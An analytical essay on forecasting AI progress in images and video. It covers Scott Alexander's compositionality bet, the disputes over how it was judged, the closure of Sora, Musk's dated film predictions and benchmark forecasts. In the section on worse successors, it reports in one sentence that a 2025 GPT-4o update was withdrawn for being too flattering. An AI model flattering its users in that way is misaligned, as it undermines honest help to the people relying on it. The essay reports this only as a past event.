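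Language models now offer a way around that limit. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon for a poster about the kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot. The model wrote the poster in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes, colours and lettering, and software drew it from that code. Because each element is separate, a person can change a word or move the bird in a drawing program, and the model can revise the poster by editing the code.

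After the first attempt, Willison had to ask for a more realistic face and for text that fitted inside its label, partly because the tool he used couldn't show the model its drawing. He checked the statistics on the finished poster and found them correct. He thinks code now works better than dedicated image models for diagrams, posters, interface parts and game graphics, but that image models are still useful for photorealistic pictures.

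This is one experienced user's opinion, backed by a few examples but no blind votes. The change still matters for forecasting because a leaderboard of image models may omit the competing method. The leaderboard's ratings could then level off while the graphics people use kept improving, or a new entrant could seem to appear suddenly.

The best available quality can start improving faster when one method overtakes another, even if neither method changes its pace. Suppose that, for posters, image models are rated 1100 and gain 60 points a year, while language models that draw through code are rated 900 and gain 260. Code catches up after one year, and from then on the best available poster improves by 260 points a year instead of 60, more than four times as fast. As with ships and rockets, forecasters can predict the break by rating both methods on the same prompts, but not by following only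 the leader.

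## A three-year bet on whether image models would follow instructions

An image model can draw everything in a prompt and still put the parts together wrongly. When people asked DALL·E 2 for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it sometimes put the lipstick on the astronaut. In June 2022, two people bet on how soon image models would have compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the right arrangement. They set the prompts, the deadline and the pass mark in advance, so anyone can follow this forecast from start to finish, which is rare for claims about generated media.

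### The terms, and why each side took them

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had tried to get DALL·E 2 to design stained-glass windows. He thought a slightly better language model would fix most of its mistakes. One reader, Vitor, thought the mistakes showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general artificial intelligence.

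They agreed to give five prompts to the best image model available on 1 June 2025, with Alexander choosing the model. Slightly reworded, the prompts were:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that has a key in its mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
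4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space with a fox in his arms, the fox wearing lipstick.
5. In pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands.

The model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. A prompt passed if at least one picture was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed three passes to win. If the two bettors disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide. Gwern had already argued that DALL·E 2's problems all looked solvable with known techniques.

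The stake was almost certainly $100. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* quotes the terms with that stake and ends by asking Vitor for $100. Surge AI, a company whose human raters test models for AI developers, instead reported that Alexander stood to win $3,000.

Alexander based his forecast on how well newer language models had handled prompts that earlier ones failed. In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, had published simple prompts that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 got wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander ran nine of them through a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of six. He concluded that when critics publish a list of failures,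 the next model usually fixes most of them within a year or two.

Some of that improvement may have been luck. Language models give varying answers, so a prompt somebody picked because one attempt failed might succeed on a second attempt with the same model. Alexander tried a similar prompt alongside each original, which guards against a developer having patched the published examples, but not against this kind of luck.

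He also made a more specific forecast than the bet required. He guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL·E 3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all of these problems. OpenAI released DALL·E 3 within that time, in September 2023, but it failed three of the five prompts.

### How the scores moved

| Date | Model | Who judged | Prompts passed |
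|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | Alexander | 3 |
| Soon afterwards | Imagen, same pictures | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI's raters | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, looking back | 3 |
| 1 June 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

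Alexander declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had persuaded Google to run the prompts through its unreleased Imagen model, and judged that it got the cat, the llama and the farmer right. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. Alexander gave the farmer, a robot in a little hat, the benefit of the doubt because the swap had made the prompt harder. Another Google model, Parti, passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh picture, one past the limit.

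Many readers thought Alexander had been too generous, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had ten of his raters judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama because some thought the supposed bell looked like a globe. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. With only one clear pass, Alexander withdrew his claim.

Surge AI also had 20 raters compare Imagen's pictures with DALL·E 2's for the same prompts. The raters found Imagen more accurate on three prompts and DALL·E 2 more accurate on two. They saw a much smaller gap between the two models than Alexander's scores of 3 and 0 had suggested.

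In another test, Chen's team showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody who saw the cat picture mentioned a factory, and they placed the scene on a stage or a countertop. A viewer who already knows the prompt tends to find what it describes, and Chen admitted that he had done this himself with the astronaut and the fox. This bias would inflate the scores of anyone who reads the prompt first, as Alexander and most of the raters did.

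The second check, in January 2024, was close. Surge AI found nine of DALL·E 3's ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures correct, but none of its raven, llama or astronaut pictures. Two astronaut pictures nearly passed. Chen showed them to people who write image prompts for a living and asked them to describe each one. In one, they saw a fox in red lipstick floating beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they took the red at its mouth for a tongue or a cherry. If Chen had accepted either picture, DALL·E 3 would have passed a third prompt and the bet would have ended 17 months early.

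Alexander later scored Imagen 3's pictures from December 2024 as three passes, including a llama that was finally correct. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the five prompts through ChatGPT's image generator, and all five pictures were right on the first try. Alexander dates this model to May 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March, so the model had been out for almost ten weeks when the reader tested it. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to count the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

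Chen's raters had marked down orange-looking balls, so they might have rejected that picture. Some readers also thought the stained glass was unconvincing. Without those two pictures the score would still be three, and the bet allowed nine more tries at each prompt. The final verdict therefore depended much less on the judge than the earlier verdicts had.

Even with written terms, Alexander's winning date could have been September 2022, January 2024, December 2024 or March 2025, depending on who looked at the pictures and how strictly they judged them. All the judges agreed that the models were improving, but they disagreed by up to two and a half years about when the models had improved enough for him to win.

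Vitor conceded in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, admitting to having been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and added that a two-year bet would have gone the other way, which is correct by Chen's scores. Vitor also objected that Alexander had announced the 2022 win without asking, and denied ever agreeing to the robots. Alexander wrote in his final account that they had both agreed to them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, he acknowledged the complaint, including that he had slightly changed the terms to suit the models' limitations.

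### What the best of ten measures

The ten tries made the bet much easier for Alexander than it sounds. If a model gets a picture right with probability p, and the tries are independent, it passes a prompt with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The table applies this to the whole bet, assuming that all five prompts are equally hard.

| Chance that one picture is right | Chance of passing a prompt in ten tries | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of winning if only first tries counted |
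|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 50% |

A model that draws the scene correctly once in 15 attempts has an even chance of winning the bet. If only first attempts counted, it would need to be right half the time. One of Alexander's readers argued more simply that three good pictures out of 50 could be enough, so Vitor was betting against a success rate of 6%.

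DALL·E 3 got 11 of 50 pictures right, or 22%, and according to the table it should almost certainly have won. It lost because all its successes came from two scenes, nine from the cat and two from the farmer. For some combinations, such as a bell on a tail, its chance of success seems to have been close to zero, so more tries wouldn't help much. The best-of-ten rule therefore mostly tests how many kinds of scene a model can draw at all.

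A user who makes one picture cares about the success rate, which rose more from DALL·E 3 to GPT-4o than the change from two passes to five suggests. With one try at each prompt, DALL·E 3 would have averaged about 1.1 correct pictures, while GPT-4o got all five. Five successes in five tries imply that GPT-4o's true success rate on prompts like these is probably above 55%, at least double DALL·E 3's.

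### What forecasters expected along the way

Alexander's yearly forecasting contest included a question on whether an image model would win the bet during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The answer was no, although traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had put the chance at 62%. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, from 85 forecasters.

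The two numbers may come from different times, because Metaculus gives no date for its 90%. The question was open from 22 December 2022 to 31 December 2023, so the 90% may be the closing forecast, made when forecasters could try DALL·E 3, or an earlier one.

The 62% is probably a price from late 2023. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party directory, lists the market at 62% with 187 traders, next to dozens of other questions about 2023. Most of those stand at 1–3% or 98–100%, because by the end of the year people knew the answers, such as whether Bitcoin was above $30,000. By then anyone could also have run the five prompts through DALL·E 3, so the remaining doubt must have been mostly about how Chen would judge the pictures. His 2022 ruling had already shown that he was strict. When he ruled against Alexander again, several traders were furious.

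One miss is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasters are in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* reports that over the contest's 50 questions Metaculus did better than 99.5% of the participants and Manifold better than 89%. A forecaster who gives 90% to ten events should expect to be wrong about one of them. But on this question the 90% forecast was much worse than the 62% forecast, with a squared error of 0.81 compared with 0.38. A 50% forecast would have had a squared error of 0.25.

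A straight line through Surge AI's scores would have forecast the bet quite well. The best model passed one prompt in September 2022 and two in January 2024, or one more every 16 months, which puts the third pass in May 2025, a month before the deadline. Two points are hardly a trend, and the line would not have predicted that the next model to win would pass all five prompts. Still, a forecaster at the start of 2024 could have used it to see that the bet was close to even. This worked only because the same company had judged both points. A forecaster who had used Alexander's own score of three for 2022 would have thought the bet already settled, or concluded that the models had got worse.

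### Whether five out of five means mastery

When Alexander announced the result, he described it as a bet that AI would "master" image compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL·E 2, but disputed the word "master". He argued that succeeding on a few prompts of one kind doesn't show that a model can handle such prompts in general.

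He supported this with his own prompt, which asked for five figures lined up across a stage in a fixed order. The first was a person with one arm, followed by a dog with five legs and a bear with three heads. After them came a child who was carrying a donkey, and last a doctor with a wheelless bicycle to carry. GPT-4o got the scene wrong on four consecutive attempts. In the first picture the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus says it took him less than an hour to find half a dozen such failures.

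Alexander also found a limit when he asked for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. The prompt also called for a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth, but the raven ended up perched almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. Alexander compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and has to draw it from memory. He expected the problem to go away when systems can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. Some readers got closer to the requested scene by having ChatGPT rewrite the prompt first, or by using a reasoning model. Readers again argued about whether the results counted, such as whether the raven held the key or merely had it stuck to its beak.

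Marcus's other objection was contamination. Alexander had published the five prompts in 2022, so the training data could have included them or pictures made to fit them. Marcus said that Alexander had not considered this. Alexander replied that GPT-4o does equally well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. One sceptical reader had suggested a deep-sea diver with a rabbit in eyeshadow, and called the picture Alexander then produced convincing. Marcus also reports a success on a new prompt, a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball on top of it. A handful of examples can't rule out contamination, but contamination looks like a poor explanation for most of the improvement.

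Marcus also says that GPT-4o does worse on prompts nobody has discussed before. His five-figure prompt isn't a fair test of that, because it is longer than any of Alexander's and most of its details contradict nearly every photograph of a dog, a bear or a bicycle. The half-full wine glass was the same kind of problem. A test for contamination would need new prompts that match the old ones in length and strangeness.

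Prompt length alone makes a large difference, as with the 26 labelled objects in Google's alphabet video. A model that gets each detail right 95% of the time would draw a scene with six details correctly in 74% of attempts, and a scene with 11 details in 57%. Alexander's prompts have about six details each and his fox has about 11, so the same model could look nearly perfect on the prompts and unreliable on the fox. "Mastery" therefore has a definite meaning only for a given prompt length.

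The dispute about scaling is harder to settle with this bet. Alexander took the result as support for his view that AI systems get better by matching deeper patterns, without a fundamentally new ingredient. Vitor's stronger claim, that the problem was AI-complete, looks wrong for scenes this simple. But OpenAI had built the winning model's image generation into a language model rather than just making a bigger DALL·E 2, and DALL·E 3, the ordinary successor that Alexander had predicted, fell short. A forecaster who trusted the trend would have been roughly right about the date but partly wrong about the cause. Gwern came closer to the actual route by suggesting that fusing a real language model with an image model would work much better.

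Marcus also predicts that, because of limits inherent in language models, counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This is a fairly safe prediction, because even a model that gets 99% of details right would fail about half of all prompts with 69 details, and a critic can always add more. Readers on Astral Codex Ten noted that human artists would also slip on a long enough list. A better test, based on Marcus's own search, would set a maximum prompt length, give a critic one hour, and count the clear failures that a competent illustrator would have avoided. For GPT-4o in July 2025, the critic's count was about six, though nobody gave the same prompts to an illustrator.

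## What "it only gets better" asserts, and how such claims have fared

Alexander and Vitor had written terms, and people still argued for three years about who had won. "AI only gets better" has no terms at all. People use the sentence for at least four claims, each harder to satisfy than the one before:

- No decline: the best system that people can use will not get worse.
- Better successor: the next system will beat the last one on the dimension that matters.
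- Steady pace: quality will keep improving as fast as it has lately.
- Deadline: AI will do a particular thing by a particular date.

The argument that quality won't decline is that software doesn't wear out, so a company that releases a bad model can keep selling the old one. Open models also limit any decline, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. If every commercial image service closed tomorrow, people would still have FLUX.2 [dev], which should win about one vote in four against the best model in Artificial Analysis's autumn ratings. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that this year's best system loses a blind vote to last year's. Anyone who saved last year's pictures could run that vote, even if the old system had closed.

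The argument that a model's successor will be better is that developers test models before release and can hold back one that does worse. A release that did worse than its predecessor would refute the claim, but only on a measure the user chose beforehand, because nearly every new model is better at something.

Every trend forecast assumes a steady pace, and past rates have often predicted costs better than experts did. A lasting speedup or slowdown on an unchanged measure would refute that assumption. By that standard, it has done badly in 2026. The loss of OpenAI's language models began to fall about seven times faster in METR's analysis, while the company's image ratings went from gaining at least 140 points a year to gaining about 58.

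Whether a deadline claim comes true depends on the pace of improvement and on where the threshold lies. Suppose someone predicts that an image model will reach a rating of 1300 on the autumn scale by a certain date. That rating is enough to win about 65% of votes against the best model in that edition. At 140 points a year, OpenAI's pace through most of 2025, such a model would arrive around June 2027, and at 58 points a year, around July 2028. If the predicted date passes without one, the claim is wrong, provided that everyone agrees on what the threshold was.

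### What happened to Sora

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, looks like an obvious counterexample to the claim of no decline. OpenAI previewed it in February 2024, and *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a new version with its own app on 30 September 2025. OpenAI thought the new version might be the "GPT-3.5 moment for video", referring to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Less than six months after the launch, on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gave 24 September as the date developers' access would end.

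OpenAI left video generation even though its model hadn't got worse. The model used a great deal of computing power that OpenAI wanted for coding and business products, and downloads had fallen 45% by January. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts the losses at roughly $1 million a day and daily users at under half their peak of about a million, which works out at a loss of more than $2 a day for each remaining user. A deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion also fell through before any money changed hands.

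When OpenAI announced the closure, Sora 2 Pro, the better version, ranked 19th on Artificial Analysis's text-to-video leaderboard, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. The no-decline claim held because anyone willing to switch could still get better video than Sora's. If OpenAI had been the only company selling good AI video, the closure would have made the best available system worse.

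People who cared about something other than the rating may have lost out. Sora's app let users insert themselves into clips, and Sora 2 Pro made clips of up to 25 seconds. ByteDance's model reached only 15 seconds until its July release raised the limit to 30. Across those two companies' apps, the maximum clip length therefore fell for about three months, although other companies may have offered longer clips. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported later in the year that the loss may not be permanent.

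Other withdrawals in 2026 moved users or features to other products. In June Google switched off image generation in its Pixel Studio app and sent users to Gemini and Nano Banana, according to Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了* (2026), a Chinese article on AI products that closed. Google had already shut Project Mariner, an experimental agent that used a web browser, and moved its features into larger products.

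Restrictions are a less obvious kind of decline. A reporter found in GZERO Media's *Welcome to your AI video fever dream* that Luma AI's Dream Machine refused to make videos of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Barack Obama or the Pope giving speeches, but allowed one of the basketball player Michael Jordan. There are good reasons for such filters, but a system that refuses is useless to a satirist who wants a president in the clip. A developer can add a filter at any time without changing the model, and a leaderboard whose prompts avoid politicians would show no change.

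### When the next version is worse

The claim that a model's successor will be better has clear exceptions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users missed the old model's manner that OpenAI brought that model back for paying customers within days. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but those tests didn't measure the manner these users missed.

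Some people took their disappointment with GPT-5 as a sign that AI was a normal technology after all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), the computer scientists best known for that view, told readers who had adopted it for this reason that they might not have understood it. A single release, whether weak or spectacular, is poor evidence about a trend.

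In generated media, what gets worse is often the price. GPT Image 2 and Google's Veo 3 both cost more at launch than their predecessors.

A weaker version of the claim, that each new model is rated higher than the last, has held up well. OpenAI's image models have six ratings in the autumn edition, from DALL·E 2 to GPT Image 2.5, and each is higher than the one before. If a forecaster knew nothing else and treated each release as an independent draw with the same unknown chance of improvement, the standard estimate after five improvements out of five would be (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, for the next one. That may be too low, because developers seldom release a flagship that loses to its predecessor in their own tests. The estimate covers only ratings from blind votes, not whether the next model will be cheaper, faster or less likely to refuse a request.

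### Twelve dated predictions

Only predictions that could have failed can test claims about steady progress or deadlines. The table below includes only predictions that were published before the outcome, gave a deadline no later than 31 December 2026, and described what AI would be able to make or do in terms an outsider can at least roughly check. It excludes claims about jobs or whole industries.

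The table's twelve rows come from three sources. The first is Alexander's bet and his 2023 forecasting contest. The second is a set of forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, either commissioned from the forecasting platform Hypermind or compared with the commissioned ones. They cover two AI benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level). The third is Elon Musk, who founded the company that makes the Grok models and is the only laboratory head in the table. The rows aren't a random sample, so the totals aren't a success rate for predictions in general.

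| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | Best MATH score in June 2022 will be about 13% | 50% | Progress was faster |
| June 2022 | Alexander | An image model will pass three of his five prompts by June 2025 | Passed all five | On target |
| June 2022 | Vitor | It won't | Passed all five | Progress was faster |
| June 2022 | Alexander | A bigger DALL·E 3 will solve all such prompts within a year or two | DALL·E 3 came out in time but failed three | Progress was slower |
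| July 2022 | Steinhardt, and separately Metaculus | Ranges for MATH and MMLU in June 2023 | 69.6% and 86.4%, both well inside the ranges | On target |
| Mid-2022 | Superforecasters in a tournament | MATH will almost certainly be no higher than 55% in 2024 | 69.6% by June 2023 | Progress was faster |
| Mid-2022 | Hypermind forecasters | Best MMLU score in June 2023 will be about 72.5% | 86.4% | Progress was faster |
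| February 2023 | Metaculus | Better than 90% chance that AI will make videos of at least ten seconds in 2023 | It did | On target |
| 2023 | Metaculus | 90% chance that an image model will win Alexander's bet in 2023 | None did | Progress was slower |
| Autumn 2025 | Musk | His studio will release a great AI-made game by the end of 2026 | Deadline still to come | Open |
| October 2025 | Musk | Grok will make a watchable film by the end of 2026 | Seven-minute episode in October 2026 | Open |
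| July 2026 | Musk | A full-length AI *Odyssey* by the end of 2026 | The same seven minutes | Open |

Of the nine settled predictions, three were on target, four underestimated the pace of progress and two overestimated it. This gives the optimists only limited support, because the nine predictions rest on about four developments: two language models, the image bet and the first ten-second videos. Four of the nine concern the image bet or its prompts, including one about when somebody would win it.

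Whether forecasts are too optimistic or too pessimistic also depends on the subject. Forecasters underestimated AI performance on mathematics and exams. On pictures that had to match a prompt, one sceptic was too pessimistic, while Alexander and the Metaculus crowd expected success too soon.

The ten-second video question was easy because it set a minimum length but hardly any standard of quality. In mid-February 2023, traders on Manifold were a little less confident than forecasters on Metaculus. One trader who bet on yes and won found all the videos available at the end of the year disappointing and close to useless. We can learn little from the correct forecast about whether anyone would want to watch the videos.

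### Sceptics and enthusiasts without dates

Most public statements about AI video are too vague to test. Before OpenAI had released Sora, a GZERO Media reporter asked Dream Machine for a video of a baseball player hitting a home run. The clip showed an old man contorting himself, half swinging and half preparing to catch, with a bat that changed size. The reporter concluded that Hollywood "shouldn't be worried just yet". In the same article, Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, expected video to improve along the same curve as images. The reporter was right about the clips and Reiners seems to have been roughly right, but neither gave a date, so no later event could have proved either of them wrong.

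In September 2026 an enthusiast on X posted a clip of New York in 1993, made with Seedance 2.5, and wrote that if this was the level of AI creations, it was "over for Hollywood". *Viral video tries to prove AI is the death of Hollywood* (Fear, 2026) lists the errors viewers found in the clip: extra fingers, nonsense on the signs, identical pedestrians side by side, people walking into moving traffic and two Empire State Buildings.

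The two clips suggest progress. The baseball video had serious faults in its main subject, while the New York video's faults were mostly in the details, and many viewers praised its authentic look. But different people chose the prompts, and the person who posted the New York clip wanted to impress, so the comparison can't show how fast the progress was.

### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

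The usual evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes from forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned from Hypermind. Its forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For MATH in June 2022, they expected about 13%, but the best score was 50%, which they had considered very unlikely.

Nearly all of that error came from one model. Google's Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50% at almost exactly the deadline. If Google had published a month later, Hypermind's forecast would have been nearly double the true figure. Since one jump can reverse the direction of the error, the miss is better evidence that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow than that they always err in the same direction.

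Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasoning. He gave each forecast as a probability distribution, which can be tested by checking where the result falls in it. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile, meaning he had put a 41% chance on a result that low or lower. The MMLU score fell at the 66th. Metaculus had similar forecasts and did slightly better.

His reasoning was less accurate than his totals. He had listed several ways in which MATH scores could rise, and thought a gain of 14 points easy to imagine. The actual gain was 18, and afterwards he estimated where it came from:

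- a better balance between model size and training data: 4 points
- a bigger model: 5
- more training data: 2
- practice on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions: 8
- less training on mathematics in particular: −1

He had overlooked two of these, the extra data and the loss from having less mathematics in it. The new record-holder's final training included 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. One lesson he drew was that a new system can get worse in one respect while improving overall. The better-successor claim has the same weakness.

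Steinhardt also looked at a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records in earlier contests) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, apparently because they hadn't taken Minerva into account. They later raised their forecasts, but by August 2023 Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed their new 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed theirs for that benchmark. Both chances should be near 5% for a well-calibrated forecaster. For the AI experts' forecasts they were 15% and 30%, so the experts were also overconfident, but less so.

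These comparisons measure forecasts against one another, and Steinhardt included his own in the ranking. Still, forecasters who had just seen a surprise and used wide ranges did well a year later, so a forecaster should probably widen the range after a surprise before shifting its centre. The implication for images is less clear, because the forecasters in the table erred in the other direction.

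### Elon Musk's film

Unlike most laboratory heads, Musk attaches dates to his predictions. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that the first really good AI video game could arrive the following year (Kanchwala, 2025, *First Really Good AI Video Game Can Be Expected Next Year*). Later that year he promised a "great" game from his own studio by the end of 2026. Around the same time, according to PC Gamer, he predicted that Grok would make a film that was "at least watchable" by the end of 2026 and "really good movies in 2027". Ganguly, in *Grok will make a watchable movie before the end of next year*, connects the film prediction with an update to Grok's video tool on 5 October 2025.

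On 22 July 2026 Musk made the claim more specific, saying that Grok would produce a full-length *Odyssey* before the end of the year that was "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie*, 2026). Christopher Nolan's film of the same poem had just come out, and Musk had been attacking it for weeks.

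A seven-minute first episode had appeared by late October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan's film*, reports that viewers on X mocked its abrupt scene changes, plastic-looking characters and modern English dialogue. One thought the hard cuts showed where one prompt ended and the next began. A few others called the episode a good step forward. The number of episodes to follow wasn't included in the announcement.

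The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences counts a film as a feature if it runs longer than 40 minutes. Musk's team released seven minutes in about three months, so it would have to work roughly seven times as fast to reach 40 minutes by New Year's Eve. This estimate is crude because other episodes may be nearly finished, but the *Odyssey* prediction will probably fail on length alone.

The earlier prediction could be judged right or wrong, because "watchable" has no agreed meaning. Some viewers watched the episode and liked it. People who reply to an announcement on X aren't a fair sample of an audience. A film that disappoints next to Nolan's, which has taken $1.79 billion, might still be watchable. It is also unclear whether Grok made the film. A human director, Dev Walker, worked on it with a company called Wonder Studios, and the more they chose and edited, the less the result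 shows about the model.

The step from clips to films is larger than the step from short clips to long ones. A 90-minute film needs 180 clips of 30 seconds each. If a model gets each clip right 95% of the time, the chance that all 180 are right on the first try is only about one in 10,000. A studio can cheaply remake the nine or so bad clips, but this doesn't ensure consistency, since a character can look right in every clip and still look different from one clip to the next. Forecasts based on the quality of single clips leave out this problem.

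### Tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't

Scores on MATH rose faster than most forecasters expected, but AI is taking longer than Musk promised to make a film that people enjoy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, on which AI has improved rapidly. When they gave agents open-ended research to do, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

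One likely reason is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which answers succeeded. Software can check a sum or run a program millions of times a day at almost no cost, but people have to judge a film. A voter can compare two pictures in about ten seconds, so a thousand votes take under three hours. Comparing two 90-minute films takes three hours, so a thousand votes take 3,000 hours. Pictures have no correct answer but allow quick feedback, which puts them somewhere in the middle, while feature films are close to the worst case.

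The table fits this argument only loosely. The benchmark rows concern language models and the image rows concern image models, so the rows differ in technology as well as in kind of task. Alexander's prompts were also fairly easy to check, yet both he and Metaculus were too optimistic about the dates.

One objection to the argument is that a first round of results can show a gap, but only repeated tests can show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues say they plan to repeat their tests as models improve. Another objection is that developers can turn some open-ended tasks into verifiable ones, as they have partly done for pictures by training networks to imitate human votes. In a separate 2026 note, Narayanan accepts that the limits his team found in agents' creativity and judgement might disappear soon, and he bases his main argument on other grounds.

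That argument is about what follows when AI does meet a threshold. A year earlier, Narayanan writes, many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have now reached that point. They ship code moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. Someone could have correctly predicted that AI would write nearly all the code and still been wrong about the effect on output. "Over for Hollywood" is also a claim about effects, so even a model that makes perfect clips wouldn't be enough to show that it's true.

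Replies to the November essay have mostly not discussed the gap between the two kinds of task. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, the business adviser Neely (2026) agrees that procedure and habit are now a bigger obstacle than AI's ability in most organisations, and mentions that redesigning procedures too quickly can break useful controls. But Neely doesn't say whether open-ended ability is falling behind.

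In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also said that treating AI as a normal technology is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example from AI systems that improve themselves. Trend forecasters make the same exception, usually without saying so. The exception makes Narayanan's view more honest but harder to test, because its defenders and critics would first have to agree on what counts as a discontinuity.

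### What a calibrated version would contain

Each of the failed or untestable claims above lacks at least one of four things: a measure, a date, a probability and a judge. This invented example has them all:

There is a 75% chance that the best image model on general sale on 31 December 2027 will win at least 60% of 2,000 blind votes against GPT Image 2.5. In the test, each model makes one picture for each of 500 fixed prompts at its default settings, and a university recruits the voters and publishes the results.

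The measure is a share of votes between two particular models, so changes to a leaderboard's prompts can't affect it. The organisers should generate and save GPT Image 2.5's pictures now, in case OpenAI withdraws the model as it did Sora. With 2,000 votes, chance would move the result by about two percentage points either way, which is small enough for a threshold of 60%.

A forecaster can also check whether 75% is sensible. A 60% share corresponds to a lead of about 70 rating points. OpenAI's slow recent pace of 58 points a year would give about 76 points by the deadline, and the 2025 pace would give about 183. The claim therefore comes true if progress roughly matches or exceeds its slowest recent pace. A critic who expects a real plateau might say 40%, which would make the disagreement between the two definite.

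The outcome of a forecast depends as much on how it is judged as on the calculation behind it. Chen and Alexander counted different numbers of correct pictures in the same set. After scores on MATH reached 69.6%, commenters argued about whether a score of 84.3% should count, because the model had used a program to do its calculations. The trader who won on the ten-second videos made money on 30 of 42 contest markets, but blamed a large share of the big losses on misreading a question or missing something simple. A source of judgments can also shut down, as Yupp.ai, a website where the public rated AI models, did in spring 2026, within about a year of its launch and after attracting 1.3 million users.

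Most people assign probabilities poorly. About 3,300 people entered Alexander's 2023 prediction contest, and Astral Codex Ten reports that answering 50% to every question would have scored very slightly better than the average answers did. Saying that something "will" happen in effect gives it a probability of nearly 100%. If it doesn't happen, the squared error is close to 1, about four times the 0.25 from answering 50%.

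One good result doesn't show that someone is a good forecaster. Five of the top fifteen entrants in Alexander's 2022 contest entered again in 2023, and on average they beat 88% of the field, which is good but far from winning. Someone who gave twenty claims like the one above a 75% chance each, and saw fifteen come true, would look perfectly calibrated. But twenty claims are so few that the person's true success rate could still be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.
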